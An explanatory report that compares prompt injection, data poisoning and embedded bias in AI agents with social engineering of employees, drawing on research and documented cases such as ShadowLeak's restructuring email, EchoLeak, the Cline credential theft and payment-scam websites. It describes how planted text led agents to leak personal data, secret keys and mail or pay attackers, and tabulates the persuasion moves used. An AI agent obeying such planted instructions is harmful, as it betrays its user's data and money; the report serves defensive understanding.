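# Prompt injection, data poisoning and embedded bias in AI agents, compared with the social engineering of people

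## What is being compared?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can also send email, run code or make payments. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can act by itself, which gives thieves and spies a reason to steer it. They may not have to break into a computer to do so.

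An agent can come to do harm in three main ways. Prompt injection places an outsider's instructions in text that the agent reads while working. Data poisoning is tampering with the material from which the model learns. Embedded bias is a slant in the model's judgements that comes from training but that nobody planted.

People who handle money or secrets for an employer face problems that look similar. Swindlers lie to them, rivals and foreign intelligence services recruit them, and their own prejudices mislead them. Organisations might therefore treat an AI agent as a new sort of employee and apply the remedies they already use on their staff. Whether that works depends on how similar the two cases really are.

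### How an agent works

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards body, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. According to the notice, organisations can run such systems with little or no human oversight.

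An agent's model and software work together in a cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. At the start, this text consists of the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is an output that the software carries out as an action, such as running a command or opening a file. After a tool call, the software adds the result to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The cycle ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls for a single request.

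For example, a user in an accounts department might ask an agent to pay the week's invoices. At first, the model's context contains the firm's payment rules, the request, and descriptions of three tools, one each for opening the mailbox, looking up suppliers and making payments. The model outputs a call to the mailbox tool, and the software fetches the emails and adds their text to the context. The model runs again and outputs a call to look up the first supplier. The software returns the supplier's record, and the model outputs a call to make the payment. After dozens of rounds, the user gets a short message reporting that the invoices are paid.

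The model in this example only writes text. The software turns some of that text into payments, so anyone who can influence the text can influence the payments. After the first round, much of the context comes from people who are neither the developer nor the user, and anyone with the department's email address can add to it.

Codex attaches a role to each item in its context. Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the item should have, with the developer's instructions ranking above the user's. But the model still receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this shared channel.

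The damage a misdirected agent can do depends on its tools. An agent that can read invoices but not pay them cannot lose money by itself. Under the rule that security engineers call least privilege, a person or an agent gets only the access that the task needs.

### Social engineering and the Arup fraud

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into acting against their own or their employer's interest, instead of breaking a technical barrier. It usually needs a pretext, which is a false identity or story that makes the request look legitimate. An everyday example is a phishing email, in which a stranger poses as a bank or a colleague. Commercial websites use a milder, related technique called a dark pattern, an interface designed to steer users into choices they did not intend, for example by ticking the box for a paid extra in advance.

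A fraud in January 2024 shows how the full-scale version works. It deceived a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. The best official account is *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator's question in June 2024. The reply does not name Arup, but the firm had identified itself the month before, as the South China Morning Post reported in *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

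In mid-January the employee received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He first suspected phishing, according to the police account in Magramo's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*. The sender then invited him to a group video conference, where he saw the chief financial officer and several other people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew, and he dropped his doubts. Police told the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2024) that he was the only real person on the call. The others were deepfakes, which are synthetic video and sound made with AI to imitate real people.

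The police concluded that the fraudster had made the whole conference in advance. In the Hong Kong government's account, the fraudster used public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice, so the two sides never interacted. After giving the instructions, the fraudster ended the meeting on some excuse and sent the remaining payment orders by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office. The money had gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

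Police put the loss at about HK$200 million, or US$25.6 million. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, but ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* reports that the company declined to confirm the sum.

In the World Economic Forum interview *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the episode "technology-enhanced social engineering". He would not class it as a cyberattack in the strict sense, because the criminals had not compromised the firm's systems or touched its data. After the incident, he was curious and tried to fake a live video of himself with free software. It took about 45 minutes, and the result was not very convincing.

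The employee had the authority to move the money, so the fraudsters needed only to give him a reason. They did not defeat a password or exploit a software flaw. His first instinct was correct, but the video call overcame it because it seemed independent of the email, though both came from the same people. The demand for secrecy also gave him a reason not to mention the matter to a colleague, who might have questioned it.

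The method is still in use. In May 2024 an employee of another multinational in Hong Kong was in a faked video meeting for nearly 30 minutes, during which a false "boss" ordered a transfer of nearly HK$4 million. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) reports that US prosecutors unsealed an indictment in November 2026 alleging that three men had taken about US$129 million from companies since 2024 by faking executives and lawyers (the headline figure is in Australian dollars). The report doesn't connect the men with Arup, but the alleged pattern is similar, down to a written script meant to persuade victims not to discuss the calls with colleagues.

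### Three ways to turn an agent

In **prompt injection**, a third party puts instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. For example, an accounts agent opens an email attachment that contains an invoice and some text directed at the agent. The text enters the agent's context with everything else, and the agent sends a payment to the wrong account. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and points out that the person harmed is often the agent's own user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as a type of social engineering, which is a claim about how the attack works as well as its result.

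Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though the two often appear together in news stories. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to break its rules, for instance to obtain help that the developer has told it to refuse, and the harm falls on the developer or the public. In prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the user is usually the victim. A customer who talks a bank clerk into bending the rules is doing something like jailbreaking, while a stranger who slips a forged memo into the clerk's in-tray is closer to prompt injection. The techniques can overlap, since a planted text may contain a jailbreak. Usage also varies. NIST, for example, has a category of "direct" prompt injection in which the user is the attacker. From here on, "prompt injection" means only attacks by a third party.

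**Data poisoning** happens earlier. The attacker plants or alters material in the data a model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Outsiders can do this because developers gather much of that data from a wide range of public sources, and because later stages of training rely on examples or ratings from large numbers of people. The result may be a general change in behaviour or a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A backdoored accounts agent could pay every invoice correctly for months, then misdirect one when the trigger appeared. NIST separately classifies attacks that tamper with the model itself, such as offering a ready-made model that already contains a backdoor, though the outcome is much the same for the firm that installs it.

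**Embedded bias** is a systematic slant in a model's judgements or actions that comes from its training, whether or not anyone intended it. The slant may concern a group of people, as prejudice does, but it need not. Suppose the accounts agent treats well-formatted invoices as more reliable than untidy ones. It will then make predictable mistakes even if nobody attacks it. These become a security problem once a fraudster notices the pattern and formats fake invoices well. The closest official category is in NIST's 2026 notice. Separately from injection, poisoning and backdoors, the notice lists the risk that an uncompromised model may still behave in ways that threaten security. Its examples are models that pursue the wrong objective, which is a broader concern than bias.

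Data poisoning and embedded bias can overlap, because an attacker can poison data to create a bias. From the outside, a planted bias may look identical to an accidental one.

### The agent as an insider

The most direct attempt to treat people and agents as one category comes from personnel security, the trade that screens and monitors staff. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer made it in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published in 2025 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. An organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, and the insider exploits that legitimate access, or intends to, for unauthorised purposes. They argue that the definition also works for AI systems if "person" is replaced with "entity".

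Martin and Mercer then list similarities between humans and AIs. Both are subject to bias, say things that are wrong, and can cause harm unwittingly. Nobody can read an AI's behaviour directly off its code, just as nobody can read a person's off their anatomy (the comparison with anatomy is added here). A hostile state or a criminal group can subvert either. Martin and Mercer also list differences. Most AIs have little ability to act on physical objects, at least for now, so they have less scope for sabotage or violence. People are open to social engineering and fraud, while AIs are vulnerable to manipulation by mechanisms that are "different and less well understood".

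That last concession is important because, if the mechanisms differ, knowing how swindlers work on people may tell us little about how attackers work on agents, even where the losses look the same. The commentary argues by analogy and offers no measurements. It acknowledges that few real-life examples of AI insiders had come to light, and mentions only one, a robot that "kidnapped" twelve other robots. It also concedes that much of conventional personnel security has little solid evidence behind it, which is a problem for anyone hoping to apply it to AI agents.

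One half of their definition does apply easily to AI agents. The accounts agent has legitimate access to the payment system, as the Arup employee did, and in both cases the attacker wants to use that access without having to steal it. This comparison doesn't depend on any view about what goes on inside a model.

The other half, betrayal, is harder to apply, even to people. It is unclear whether the Arup employee betrayed anyone, because he used his access for a purpose his employer had not authorised but he believed that it had. A bookkeeper who takes bribes to approve false invoices knows that the employer has not authorised this. A third employee, neither deceived nor bribed, may approve anything from a supplier with a familiar name. An employer would treat these three people quite differently, so calling the agent an "insider" is of little use until we know which of them it resembles,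 and that may well depend on the route.

| Route | When the attacker acts | What the attacker must be able to touch | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | While the agent is working | Something the agent will read, such as an email, document or web page | A deceived employee |
| Data poisoning | Before the agent goes into use, during training | Part of the training data | A corrupted education or, where there is a backdoor, a recruited insider |
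| Embedded bias | The slant needs no attacker; someone who exploits it acts while the agent is working | Nothing in the training; only the case or request put before the agent | A prejudice or habit of judgement |

The last column contains proposals to be tested, each of which leads to predictions that could turn out false. If an agent under prompt injection is like a deceived employee, the kinds of lie that work on employees should work on agents, and a remedy such as confirming a payment through a separate channel should help in both cases. It should also make sense to compare how often attacks on each succeed. For agents, researchers use the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent takes the action the attacker wanted. None of these predictions follows if the two cases are alike only in that money ends up in the wrong account.

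## How can text that an agent reads make it act against its user?

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Prompt injection works because the model has to infer from that sequence whose instructions to follow. A clerk who opens a letter has evidence of who sent it that is separate from the words of the letter, such as the envelope, the letterhead and the way it arrived, although a forger can fake these.

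### Labels without a barrier

The software uses special markers to show the model whether each part of the context comes from the system (the company that supplies the model), the application's developer, the user or a tool. An email the agent opens counts as tool output. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the context, and no separate mechanism stops the model from acting on a sentence marked as tool output. Whether it does depends on what it learned in training.

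Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the ranking that OpenAI wants its models to learn, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. The system comes first, followed by the developer, the user and the tool. The rule is precise. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of role i permit. Going down the ranking, one role at a time:

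Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have a response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with all higher-ranking instructions, and otherwise ignore it. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

Even in theory, this rule blocks a planted instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If nobody has told the accounts agent not to change a supplier's bank details, the rule won't block an email requesting the change.

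Models also don't always follow the rule. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini extra training in which another model kept writing new lower-ranking messages to get it to break the rule, and a short program checked each reply. Across 16 tests, the average share of conflicts that GPT-5-Mini handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so they still succeeded about one time in eight.

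Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied why the labels fail. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels, then trained a simple classifier to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the differences caused by the labels.

Next, they took real messages from users and labelled them as tool output. The classifier still gave "user" an average probability of between 76% and 88% in the four models tested. If the labels governed how the models processed text, it should have classified the messages as "tool". The models represent text that sounds like a user in much the same way as text labelled as the user's.

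This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier scored the planted request as least like the user's, and 70% of the time when it scored the request as most like the user's. The four models were open and of moderate size, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

Labels have only a weak effect even when nobody is attacking. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions from different sources. In one trial, five sources each specified a different capitalization style for the same field names, and the model followed the instruction from a tool. When the operator's policy came first, in the system message, it lost most of its conflicts with later instructions in every Qwen model. In OpenAI's gpt-oss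 models, which were trained on the hierarchy, the policy won most of the conflicts in which the model acted.

By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. A clerk given contradictory orders by the boss and a supplier would probably ask someone, which would give the employer a chance to notice the problem.

### The comparison with SQL injection

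Security engineers had already solved a problem that looks very similar, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site asks for a visitor's name and pastes it into a command that looks it up. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change the command, which may make the database reveal or delete its records.

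The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database treats that text only as a value, so an attacker can't use it to change the command.

Prompt injection takes its name from this older attack. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early language model, was supposed to translate a sentence into French but followed an instruction inside the sentence instead, even when the developer's text warned it about such tricks. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). The early examples concerned text that an application's own user typed in, so most of them fall outside the third-party sense of the term.

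Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had two such inputs and was still vulnerable. Within days, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing kind of model.

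*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) first described the third-party version in February 2023 and called it indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues realised that once a model fetches web pages or emails, a stranger can give it instructions without direct access to the application. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open, and found that instructions on the page changed its behaviour even when the user couldn't see them. They compared processing fetched text to running a stranger's program. They also noticed that an attacker may only have to state a goal, because the model can fill in the steps.

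In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the remedy for SQL injection does not transfer to prompt injection. He warned that many experienced web engineers misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a continuation from all the text so far and has no separate channel for data. Engineers can train a model to respect labels or mark the data more clearly, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish commands from data.

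David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a long-standing term for a program that has privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who has none. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, still called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem in June 2026. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that existing defences reduce the risk, but that some of it remains as long as trusted and untrusted text share a context.

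A second difficulty would remain even if somebody built the missing channel. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same message can be an instruction or data, depending on the context. An invoice, for example, names an amount, an account and a date, and the user wants the agent to act on all of them. A database can safely refuse to run a visitor's name as a command, because a name never has to work as one, but an accounts agent that refused to act on anything in an email could not do its job.

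Agents may resist most of these attacks, but their resistance is probabilistic, whereas a properly written parameterised query is guaranteed to block SQL injection.

### Source and sink

To succeed, an attacker must get an instruction into the agent's context, and the agent must be able to do something harmful in response. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a method from conventional security engineering, in which an attacker needs both a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the system, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

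For the accounts agent, the mailbox is a source and the payment tool is a sink. If the agent could read only the firm's own records, an outsider could not reach it. Without the payment tool, a planted instruction could do little more than produce a misleading summary. The danger comes from combining the two, which is also what makes the agent useful.

Even a seemingly harmless action, such as opening a web page, can leak information, because the request for the page can carry data to whoever runs the site. An agent with access to private files and the web can therefore leak the files even if it has no email tool. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to get the assistant to pass secret information from a conversation to an outsider, and that the model refuses in most of the cases OpenAI knows of.

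Willison's narrower formula for this kind of theft is the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Poireault reports Fogel's caution that some attacks work with only two of the three. The accounts agent could be attacked this way, because a thief who wants a payment doesn't need private data.

The terms "source" and "sink" apply equally well to the Arup fraud. The faked video call was the source, and the employee's authority to transfer money was the sink. The firm could not have removed either without changing the employee's job.

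### The restructuring email

OpenAI illustrates its analysis with an email that outside security researchers reported to it in 2025. The text matches an email in the appendix to *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware's technical account of a flaw in ChatGPT's "deep research" mode. In this mode, the agent reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report. The researchers had connected the agent to a Gmail inbox and the web. The inbox held a genuine message from a human resources department, with an employee's name and home address, and another from the supposed attacker.

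The user then asked the agent to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a process for new employees. The agent read both messages, took the name and address from the first, and submitted them to a web address given in the second without asking the user to confirm. The attack did not require the user to open the attacker's email or be able to see the instructions in it.

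The attacker's email looked like office routine, and each step in it has a counterpart in fraud against people.

| What the sender did | The same move against a person |
|---|---|
| Presented the email as a follow-up to restructuring papers that the recipient had supposedly raised at a meeting | Inventing a shared history, as when a swindler refers to a phone call that never took place |
| Put the harmful request among ordinary chores, such as finishing job descriptions | Slipping a false invoice into a pile of real ones |
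| Stated that the assistant had full authorisation | Claiming that a senior manager has already approved the payment |
| Described the outside address as a compliance system | Using a fake website or letterhead that looks official |
| Set a deadline and warned that the report would otherwise be deficient | Creating urgency and a fear of blame |
| Gave assurances that the data was public and the site safe | Telling the victim that the request is only a formality |

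The claim of authorisation is the oddest of these. At Arup, the fraudsters worked hard to make their authority convincing, using a familiar face and voice on a video call. Here, the sender only asserted that the assistant had permission, in the same message that asked for the data, and signed off as a strategy team. The sender also wrote for two readers, addressing the chores to the employee and including the permission for the assistant.

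OpenAI reports that the email worked in 50% of tests with that one user request. The wording of the request probably mattered, because an agent that has to check every source on new employees has a reason to take an email about employee records seriously. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter overview of the same flaw, also gives a rate of about half, but for a simpler version of the attack. It adds that urgency and a more official-looking address improved the success rate considerably. Radware's technical account claims 100% for the final email. Neither company gives the number of attempts, so these figures show little more than that the attack was practical. The researchers reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

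### From blunt commands to business requests

Early attacks did not need such stories. According to OpenAI, an attacker could once simply edit a Wikipedia article to include instructions for any AI agent that visited it. Models that had not been trained on hostile text often followed such instructions. As developers trained their models to resist, attackers added elements of social engineering, and OpenAI now finds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

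The Radware researchers went through much the same development in a single project. They began with a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, which the agent recognised as malicious and refused. It also refused when they claimed that a user had asked for the transfer. The agent complied only with later versions, which included the business setting and the official-sounding destination.

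Ye and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because current models resist an attack mostly when it resembles attacks they met in training. A model could instead resist because it recognizes that the text comes from a web page and carries no authority, which would work however the attacker phrased it. If they are right, training against blunt commands protects a model from blunt commands but not from an attacker who writes like a colleague in human resources.

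Attacks that arrive through outside content still have a better chance of succeeding than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reported that about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against the model GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 3.77% for attacks hidden in material that an agent processed. The two rates come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

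The restructuring email succeeded through ordinary hacking as well as persuasion. Radware reports that it was relatively easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate. The researchers found it harder to get the agent to carry out the suspicious web request, and they managed it by studying the agent's tools and adjusting the technical details.

### Why filters struggle

An obvious defence is a filter that inspects each incoming text before it reaches the agent and blocks the malicious ones. This can work to some extent against blunt commands, although David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A malicious instruction that reads like a plausible business request is much harder to detect. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

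*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The same words are useful information if the approval happened and an attack if it did not.

One test of filters on this problem used 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which claimed authority or prior approval in one version and made a neutral remark in the other. Two filters from Meta rated all 8,400 emails. Each filter's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen email with the claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect filter would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The two filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. Both were built to spot the vocabulary of blunt attacks, which these emails did not contain,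 so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of filter. But any filter would need information from outside the email to tell a true claim of approval from a false one.

Unlike the filter, the agent has the user's request in its context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether that helped. In one condition the user asked only for a summary, so the agent should not have sent any reply. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, sent one in 54.0% of cases when the email falsely claimed authority and in 49.8% when it did not, so the claim added only about four percentage points. Some of the emails without the claim did say that an automatic reply would be fine, but the larger failure seems to be that the model understood the user's request poorly. A version of the model trained to resist prompt injection did worse, sending replies in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases.

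More background does help. In another experiment, the user delegated one type of task to an agent, and someone then asked it for something outside that scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no record of earlier dealings, and 7.0% when its context included a history of legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the same history reduced the rate less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. An agent without such a history is at a similar disadvantage to a new employee who has not yet learned what is normal in the office.

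Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that some of the problem would remain however good the model became. Suppose an agent is asked to pay a refund that the department head has supposedly approved, and even after every available check, a real approval looks identical to one a fraudster made up. The agent has the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, p. It therefore blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p and pays the fraudster with probability p. These two error rates always add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious or more obliging only exchanges one error for the other.

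The proof would apply equally to a clerk with the same email and no telephone, because it does not depend on anything specific to language models. It does not show how often two such situations arise. That depends on what the agent can check, since one call to the head of department would tell them apart.

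## Which prompt injection attacks have been documented?

The restructuring email worked on a real product, but researchers sent it and reported the flaw to OpenAI. Many published "attacks" on AI agents are similar demonstrations by researchers, and the headlines often don't make clear whether anyone lost anything.

Evidence of prompt injection attacks comes in three grades. In a demonstration, researchers make an agent misbehave under conditions they chose. With a confirmed flaw, the vendor has also accepted that its product was vulnerable and has changed it. In real use, someone who was not doing research has planted instructions for other people's agents. Evidence of real use doesn't establish harm, because the agents may have ignored the instructions.

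### Demonstrations by researchers

In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed how an add-on could expose a user's private messages. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an agent with two tools, a legitimate one for WhatsApp and one that claimed to supply a random fact each day. The researchers controlled only the second. An agent's context includes a description of every tool it has, so they put instructions about WhatsApp in their tool's description. The agent could then send the user's whole message history to a stranger's phone number, in what looked like an ordinary message. A contractor hired to water an office's plants could deceive staff in a similar way by leaving a forged notice beside the post tray.

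AI browsers are an attractive target because they act inside websites where the user has already logged in. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the research arm of a security company, describes two controlled tests. In one, a single calendar invitation from the researchers caused Perplexity's Comet browser to disclose the user's saved passwords. In the other, the same kind of browser went through an entire phishing scam as the victim in less than four minutes, without human involvement. Both resemble ordinary phishing, except that the attacker did not have to deceive the user.

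Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. The attacks ranged from poisoned memory to a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold Security found the Chrome flaw and showed that any other extension the user had installed could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude for Chrome starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether the click was real. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

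In the Manifold attack, the attacker forges the user's own command rather than planting text for the model to misread, so it is not really prompt injection in the sense used here. A crook who copies a manager's signature onto a standard form does much the same, since the clerk who processes the form has not been persuaded by a false story. Check Point Research found a comparable weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A settings file in a shared project could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project, before the developer had seen the file.

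Engineers can repair such flaws more fully than they can prompt injection, though news reports tend to group the two together. A program can check that a click is genuine, or refuse to run a command from an unapproved file, and the Claude Code flaw has a patch. Nobody has an equally dependable way to make a model ignore a persuasive email.

### EchoLeak and other flaws that vendors fixed

The best-known confirmed flaw is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and their organisation's files. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), an outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee an email, without access to Copilot or the organisation's other systems.

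Copilot, however, could read whatever that employee could. When the employee later asked it an ordinary work question, it retrieved the outsider's email along with the relevant internal documents. The planted instructions then made Copilot include confidential details in its reply, in a form that caused the employee's software to send them to the attacker. The attack got past several safeguards, including a filter Microsoft had built to catch prompt injection. The employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

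Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to open a link or an attachment. The employee still had to use Copilot at some point, but that condition was easy to meet.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

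The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The exploit targeted a real product, but only researchers are known to have extracted data this way. The basic method was not new. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products.

The human fraud most like EchoLeak is the pretext call to a records office, in which a stranger poses as someone entitled to a file and a helpful clerk reads it out. The clerk would remember the call, but the employee in EchoLeak asked Copilot one question, received an answer, and had no sign that an outsider had taken part. The planted instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email that contained them.

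Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options for organisations to stop Copilot from drawing on external communications in certain contexts. In terms of source and sink, this narrows the source by restricting what the model receives, but it also makes the assistant less useful.

A vendor's statement that there was "no known exploitation" gives customers limited reassurance. In ShadowLeak, the flaw behind the restructuring email, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the leak might therefore leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring, so a victim could easily have missed it. The vendor is much better placed to detect such a leak, and outsiders have to rely largely on its word.

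In December 2025, Aikido Security disclosed a weakness in automated systems that use AI agents to help manage software projects. SmarterArticles recounts that Aikido researcher Rein Daelman tested it on the public project page for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Daelman filed an issue, a public note that normally reports a bug or requests a feature. The agent that processed it had access to the project's secret keys and leaked them. Google fixed the problem within four days. That same month, another company switched on an agent with a very similar weakness.

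### The Cline release

On 21 December 2025, Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort the issues people filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue and so give the agent text to read. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent could also run commands on its host machine.

The agent could read the project's code and respond to issues, but it could not change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with a separate process that held the company's publishing credentials and published new versions of the software each night. Anyone who took control of the agent could get the credentials by tampering with the shared storage.

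The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the problem and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan went public on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. The company also began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong one, and the management page it used to check its work did not show the credential that was still active.

On 17 February an unknown party used that credential to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. Its only change made the tool install OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent, on the user's computer. The version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads.

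This is the most serious of the cases here, because an outsider published unauthorised software under a company's name and users installed it. The harm to those users seems to have been small. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no sign that anyone had accessed user data, and its code editor extensions were unaffected. LWN's headline is a little strong, because a download is not necessarily a separate machine and OpenClaw is not malware. Still, OpenClaw has full access to the system it runs on, and nobody had agreed to install it. Willison (2026) was thankful that the attacker had added nothing else.

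The link between the prompt injection flaw and the theft is inferred. Cline presents the flaw as the explanation, but it describes what an attacker could have done with the flaw and does not trace the theft. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate reconstruction, lists test issues that a suspected attacker opened and closed over a period ending on 31 January. If that identification is right, somebody besides Khan had found the flaw while Khan was still waiting for an answer. This fits the injection account well but does not show how the theft was carried out.

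Cline stopped using AI to sort issues. It also removed shared storage from every process that handles publishing credentials and switched to a publishing method that needs no long-lived secret. The company concluded that its original setup had in effect let any GitHub user run commands on its machine.

The closest human fraud is the help-desk scam, in which a criminal persuades a junior support worker to do a small favour and uses it to reach systems the worker has no authority over. The Cline agent's formal permissions were similarly misleading, because an attacker could use the agent to reach systems they did not cover. The injection alone would probably not have been enough, because people at Cline had more than five weeks to act on Khan's warning, and another eight days in which deleting the right credential would have prevented the release.

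### Websites that tried to charge agents

Criminals have also put instructions on websites for visiting agents to read. In July 2026, the security firm Zscaler described two such campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

The first used a site that posed as software documentation. Its operator had raised the site's search ranking so that an agent looking for programming help might find it. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence key as the fix for an error. The site accepted cards or a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether, and provided a fake key in return. Zscaler found ten software projects on GitHub, apparently from the same operator, that linked to similar sites.

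The operator controlled only the websites, and the scheme could work only on an agent that could make payments. Zscaler built such an agent in a closed test environment, with no real money and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them.

Nobody has shown that any agent paid outside that test. SC Media reports that none of the payments to the operator's cryptocurrency wallet matched the site's price. They were larger, and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier schemes. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, so an agent could still have paid by card.

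The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The entry is labelled "AI generated", and its source for the campaigns is Zscaler, whose report shows no loss. A count of incidents based on the monitor would therefore include a theft that nobody has documented.

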